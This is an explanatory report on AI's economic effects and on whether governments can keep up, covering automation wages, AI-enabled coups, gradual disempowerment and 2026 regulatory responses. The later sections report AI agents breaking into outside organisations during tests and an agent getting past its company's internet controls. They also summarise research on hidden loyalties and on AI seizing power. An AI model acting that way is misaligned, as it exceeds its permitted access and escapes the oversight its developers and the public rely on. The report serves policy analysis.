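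When some goods become abundant, those that remain scarce can become more expensive. Suppose a household spends £70 of every £100 on things machines can make and £30 on rent. If the machine-made goods become 99 per cent cheaper, the same goods and housing cost £30.70. But if every household uses the £69.30 it saves to compete for the same houses, most of the gain goes to landlords. Spending shifts to goods whose supply is hard to increase, as it does in Aghion and his co-authors' model of automation.

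Scarce goods must be allocated somehow, but scarcity does not settle whether a market should do it. The United States government used to assign radio frequencies through hearings on who deserved them. It began using lotteries for some in the 1980s and began holding auctions in 1994, though the frequencies were scarce throughout. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys and allocates donated ones by medical need and time on a waiting list.

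Shalizi notes that even capitalist countries provide police protection and elementary schooling free to the user, though they hire the police officers and teachers on the market. He also argues that markets respond to people's needs only to the extent that they have money. If most people had no income, they would have good reason to vote for rationing or lotteries over auctions they could never win.

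Abundance doesn't guarantee low prices. Copying a song costs almost nothing, but copyright lets the owner charge for copies. The owners of self-improving machines could likewise charge well above cost for plentiful goods unless competitors undercut them.

### Wages and the cost of computing

Hanson's economy of copied minds was an early description of a market that runs without most people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar result for an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power grows, firms automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks firms may never automate much of what people now do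 for a living, because growth does not depend on it.

People can keep working in this economy, but the cost of computing limits what they earn. An employer will not pay a person more than it would cost to get the same work from a computer. If an hour of bookkeeping takes computing power that could earn £10 elsewhere, the bookkeeper earns £10. If better software then does the job with a tenth of the computing power, she earns £1, unless computing has become more valuable.

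In the long run, total output in the model is what computers add plus what people add. Suppose a country has 100 workers, and each worker and each computer adds £20,000 a year.

| Computers | Total output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £4 million | £20,000 | 50% |
| 900 | £20 million | £20,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | £200 million | £20,000 | 1% |
| 99,900 | £2 billion | £20,000 | 0.1% |

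The workers' share approaches zero even though nobody's wage has fallen. If all 100 workers stayed at home in the last case, output would drop by a thousandth, which explains the paper's title. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the predictions striking and commend Restrepo for defining human-level AI in economic terms. The result holds only if computers can do everything that growth requires and people keep building more of them. If customers kept insisting on human nurses or teachers, computers would be poor substitutes, and their wages could rise with everyone else's income.

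Economists often answer fears about wages with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin use this principle to interpret Restrepo's paper. Even if a superintelligence surpassed people as much as people surpass ants, its time would have other uses, so it could still gain by leaving some work to people.

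Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. For each meal cooked, the machine gives up five reports and the person gives up only half a report. Both sides gain if they trade at three reports a meal. The person gets six reports for an hour's cooking instead of the one she could have written, and the machine's owner gives up six reports instead of ten to get two meals.

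But the person can never earn more than the value of ten reports an hour, because above that price the owner would have the machine cook instead. If reports sell for 5p each, she earns at most 50p an hour. The principle doesn't guarantee that she can live on this, only that she does better by trading than by refusing to, given the land, tools and prices she faces. If machine owners outbid her for the land that grew her food, she could lose far more than she gained from selling meals.

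The decline of working horses shows that a comparative advantage does not guarantee a living. After tractors and lorries arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but much of it no longer paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

### Ownership and redistribution

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own property and vote. Those who own shares in the companies that own the machines gain as income moves from workers to owners. But the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households, and most people in poor countries own none.

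Governments could spread the income more widely by taxing the machines' earnings or by buying shares for the public. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention proposals for social wealth funds and universal dividends, without endorsing them. Norway's public fund already owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982.

The tax could be quite low. In the country with 9,900 computers, a 5 per cent tax on their £198 million would give each of the 100 workers £99,000, nearly five times the wage. Ensuring that the payments continue would be harder. Workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay, whereas people who live on a dividend have little to withhold. Writers on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence over institutions that no longer need people, see this as a central danger. A national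 dividend would also do nothing for people in countries without many computers.

### Interest rates and what investors expect

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect explosive growth soon or expect AI to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save, which should also push rates up. The paper's title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.

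A standard formula puts the real rate at roughly

r = ρ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. With growth of 30 per cent, it is 31 per cent.

Actual rates are far below that. At the end of 2025, inflation-protected United States government bonds paid just under 2 per cent a year over ten years and about 2.6 per cent over thirty. The ten-year rate was around 4 per cent in 2000. Investors as a group did not think explosive growth was close to certain.

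They might still have thought explosive growth possible. Suppose they saw a one-in-ten chance of 30 per cent growth for the next ten years, and otherwise expected 2 per cent. On the same assumptions, the ten-year rate would rise only from about 3 per cent to 4, because people save mainly for the futures in which they would need the money. Government borrowing or central-bank policy can easily move rates by that much, so the test is far better at ruling out a confident expectation of explosive growth than a belief that there is a small chance of it.

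The formula also assumes that savers share in the growth. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to machines, and expect the profits to go to someone else, have good reason to save more, and this extra saving lowers interest rates. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against rapid growth if most people expect to miss out on it.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model in which everyone shares the same prospects, this fall implies that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. Workers' fears for their own incomes could also lower yields. The study covered only a few releases, and other news was moving bond prices in the same weeks.

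## Whether government would become obsolete, 2023–2026

If most of the world's income came from machines, most people would depend on government to tax it and share it out. Several writers doubt that government could still do this. They argue that law would be too slow, that a small group could use AI to seize the state, or that the state would stop needing its citizens.

### A century of change in a decade

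In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years. The United States would have started the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

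Speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the imagined decade to a normal century in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think something similar will probably happen once AI can replace human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold, because each year running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it. If AI were doing as much research as all human researchers together, the total would grow from 2 units to about 26 the next year. They expect the growth to slow to about twelvefold a year if AI does not accelerate its own software, which they give roughly an even chance of happening.

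A rough calculation suggests there would be enough researchers. Suppose ideas get harder to find, and research effort must grow 4 per cent a year to keep progress steady. The hundredth year of progress then takes about 50 times as much effort as the first. Completing it in a tenth of the time raises the effort needed at any one time tenfold, to 500 times today's level. AI research effort that had just matched humanity's and kept growing twelvefold a year would reach that level in two and a half years.

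MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up much more in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow. A medicines regulator might therefore see only a modest increase in its work, while software regulators might face nearly the full acceleration.

### The EU AI Act as a test of speed

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take even at the present pace.

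| Date | The law | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, without rules for general-purpose models | Developers can apply to use GPT-3 |
| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases GPT-4, four months after ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | Google announces its first Gemini models |
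| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI is about to release o1, which reasons at length before it answers |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | AI has just reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties | OpenAI has just disclosed that its agents hacked another company |

The law took 63 months to go from proposal to the start of enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute, which combines computing power with the gains from better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, it would have grown about 190,000-fold in that time. They estimate that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but nonsensical text. If technology moved ten times faster, 63 months would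 bring more than fifty years' worth of change at the current pace.

The EU's AI Act also shows that some of the delay in regulating AI is a choice. Lawmakers took 39 months to pass it, then gave companies and regulators another 24 months to prepare for enforcement. Halfway through the legislative process, they added rules for general-purpose models, after ChatGPT's release had shown the need for them. They also let the Commission change some technical details without a new law, including the training-compute threshold above which a model counts as a possible systemic risk.

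Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 became law six days after it was introduced in Parliament. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the pandemic as an example of delay, because advisers to the American drug regulator did not meet to consider the Pfizer vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results. But Britain's regulator had authorised the same vaccine eight days before that meeting.

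Acting quickly can lead to mistakes, however. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases that police brought under the Coronavirus Act and found that every charge was wrong. Emergency powers also depend on people noticing the emergency. Full hospitals made it obvious in 2020, but Anthropic has warned its investors that it might recognise an acceleration in its research only afterwards.

Officials could use AI to work faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building tools for this before an intelligence explosion begins and removing rules that hinder their use in government. Suppose a regulation takes two years, and four-fifths of that time goes on research, drafting and reading the public's comments. If AI did this work instantly, the regulation would still take almost five months. Ministers would still have to decide, and people accused of breaking a rule would still need time to answer.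 Voters can often judge a policy only after they have lived with it.

The argument from speed is therefore strongest against detailed rules that lawmakers write after each new development. It is weaker against rules they set in advance, such as a duty to stop training when an outside evaluator finds a specified danger. Even if such a rule took years to pass, it could take effect within a day of the finding.

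### AI-enabled coups

People who controlled better machines could still overthrow a government that reacted quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group might use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies.

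Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he fled after four days. *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of the research, notes that even dictators rely on others to keep power. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check.

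Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. Leaders could build an AI workforce that obeyed them personally instead of the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system that others later trusted. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

A plot that needs fewer people is more dangerous because it is more likely to stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has an 82 per cent chance.

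To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. An army with several suppliers would be less exposed if one tampered with its product. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

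These protections involve trade-offs. Sharing a powerful system prevents one group from monopolizing it, but gives more people the chance to misuse it. Closer government oversight restrains companies, but could give a head of state the access needed for a coup. The proposals are most convincing where they require several institutions to agree, for example by letting a legislature and a court inspect the AI that a president commands.

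In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own aims could then take power from them. This risk would deter only plotters who doubted the AI's loyalty.

A coup of this kind would not require an intelligence explosion, and it would not necessarily make government obsolete. If a president led it, the tax office and the police would continue to operate under a ruler whom nobody could remove. Government would be powerless against the plotters only if they were outsiders, such as a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

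### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control of the state without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War.

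AI could gradually remove a government's need for its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A ministry would save money by letting AI handle benefit claims, and an army would lose fewer soldiers by sending drones. A government that held back might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue, but strikes, tax revolts and refusals to fight would lose their force, leaving people with little leverage over a government that ignored the election results.

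Suppose a country taxes all income at 30 per cent. If workers earn half of that income, a general strike cuts the government's revenue by roughly half. If they earn 1 per cent, because machines produce almost everything, a strike cuts revenue by about 1 per cent.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get much of their money from oil instead of their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty because their governments have no reason to look after them. Venezuela has suffered severe poverty, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, though they cannot elect their national government. This suggests that people in a state funded by AI might live comfortably without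 political power.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. A country might therefore keep its democracy if it had strong institutions before the new income arrived.

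The danger may also be greater than in oil states, which still need people. In 1978 striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran by cutting off his main source of money. A government with machines to run its oil fields, offices and army would not be vulnerable in the same way.

*Position* proposes passing a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their reasons to help citizens. The tax could pay for public services, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI companies for money. It would protect citizens better if the constitution guaranteed them the proceeds, since a later government would find that harder to change.

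*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and other gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human institutions weaken. The assumption is doubtful. Chip factories and data centres need reliable electricity, credit and courts, so a state that decayed badly enough could slow the technology causing the decay. The objection has less force against a state that stayed efficient but stopped listening to its citizens, the case that most resembles the Gulf monarchies.

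Another reply is that people would have their own AI to warn them and organise on their behalf. This would help only if they acted while they could still strike or vote a government out, because advice is less useful once nobody needs their cooperation.

### A state that becomes too strong

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that AI could make the state either too strong or too weak. They use a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both powerful. A state that society cannot control is a "despotic Leviathan", one too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan", and one that is strong but controlled is a "shackled Leviathan". *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives China after 1949 as an example of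 a despotic Leviathan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent one and the United Kingdom as a shackled one.

AI could strengthen a state by replacing officials' judgement. A tax inspector may forgive an honest mistake, but a machine can apply the rule every time. Lawmakers also wrote many laws knowing that most minor breaches would go unnoticed, so a government that could check every payment and read every message would gain far more power from the same laws. AI could instead weaken a state if companies or other groups used it to provide security and settle disputes better than the state did.

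The theory allows for both results but gives little help in predicting which will happen. That probably depends on whether governments or private groups get the best systems first. The theory does show a problem with using AI to make government faster. Officials cause many of government's delays, but they can also refuse an unlawful order. A government that replaced them with AI might keep up with the technology, but it would lose the check that defeated Kapp and one of its reasons to care about its citizens. Bullock and his co-authors therefore want people to keep meaningful control over important decisions, even though this takes time.

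### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think institutions will have much more time. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it, not to suggest that AI is unimportant.

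"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from people's adoption of those products. Adoption is usually the slowest part. American cities got their first power stations in the early 1880s, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before electricity made much difference. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan describes a similar gap between AI models and useful products, and adds that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

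Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give existing institutions time to adapt. They also argue that a more capable system does not automatically become more powerful, because people decide what it may do. For example, a hospital can let an AI suggest a treatment but not order one, and its insurer can insist on that rule.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies. This is logically correct, but it does not show that the later effects will be sudden. A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that the essay's argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or job losses.

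Slow adoption protects hospitals and tax offices, but it offers less protection against accidents inside AI companies. An AI company can give its own researchers a new model on the day it finishes training, and METR thinks using new models internally has already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so they could do harm without any customer adopting them.

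### Binding and voluntary action in 2026

Companies and governments responded to AI risks in several ways during 2026, but few of their actions had legal force.

| Action | Legally binding? | Who judges whether it was kept |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' pauses in training and testing | No | The company itself |
| Amodei's essay and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | Nobody |
| White House accord | No | The companies' boards and the auditors they hire |
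| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales | The European Commission |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | The two governments |
| US controls on exports of AI chips | Yes | The US Department of Commerce |

The companies acted fastest. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet controls, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

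These decisions show that a company can stop quickly, at least for a while. But each company chose what to pause and when to start again, and nobody could penalise it for starting too soon. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for dangerous acceleration, but its planned measures did not include a pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slower pace in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Altman and Musk both endorsed the idea of slowing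 down.

Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving but cannot make it slow down. Slowing the industry would take an agreement among competitors, and making one without the government's permission could break competition law. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was not binding either.

### The White House accord

The American government chose to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee everything.

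Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not create a government auditor or require a common method of testing. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets the accounting rules and punishes auditors who approve false accounts. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord allows that its measures may later become law.

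Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and the companies are to announce how they will stop models from getting into other people's systems. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

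The accord will have taken four months from signature to minimum standards, compared with more than five years from proposal to enforcement for the AI Act. It moved quickly partly because nobody had to agree on definitions, penalties or rights of appeal. A company that misses a deadline will not be fined, though it will face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure.

### European enforcement

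The European Union has begun to use its legal powers over AI. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. It asked the makers of general-purpose models how they were complying with the AI Act. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office reportedly found them insufficient.

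On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told journalists that it had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

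By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information. The case might depend on the Act's exemption for research, because the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act therefore doesn't apply to the tests. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks.

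The lawmakers' exemption makes sense for a system that can hurt people only after it goes on sale, but it doesn't account for an agent with internet access, which can hurt people while its makers are still studying it.

### Diplomacy between the United States and China

No agreement to slow AI would last long without China and the United States. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, in which Washington called the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing called it "AI". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay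 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for cooperation on safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the wider summit of Pacific countries the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

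Accounts of the result differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails, while the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions only a promise of more cooperation and no major breakthrough. The more modest account is safer to rely on because BigGo Finance does not say what the guardrails are.

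An incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent from one country attacked the other's power grid, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if a government knew what its own companies' agents had done. Virkkunen's remarks suggest that even the companies may not always know.

### Will and capacity

The American record mainly shows an unwillingness to make binding safety rules. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The government could evidently write detailed, binding AI rules when it considered the aim important enough. Trump has opposed stricter safety rules because he does not want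 China to take the lead.

That position could change before the technology does, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will control them from January. They could pass a safety law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

European regulators have the will and the legal powers to act, but they lack information. If the Commission does not open proceedings until January, six months will have passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a company makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. Faster reporting and placing evaluators inside the companies would shorten the delay without slowing AI progress.

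These cases do not show that a government would be powerless against an AI company, but answering questions is much easier for a company than obeying an order that threatens its business. The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict a dangerous model in the European market or withdraw it. Such an order would test the Commission's power far better, but it would not stop the company from training a successor in the United States.
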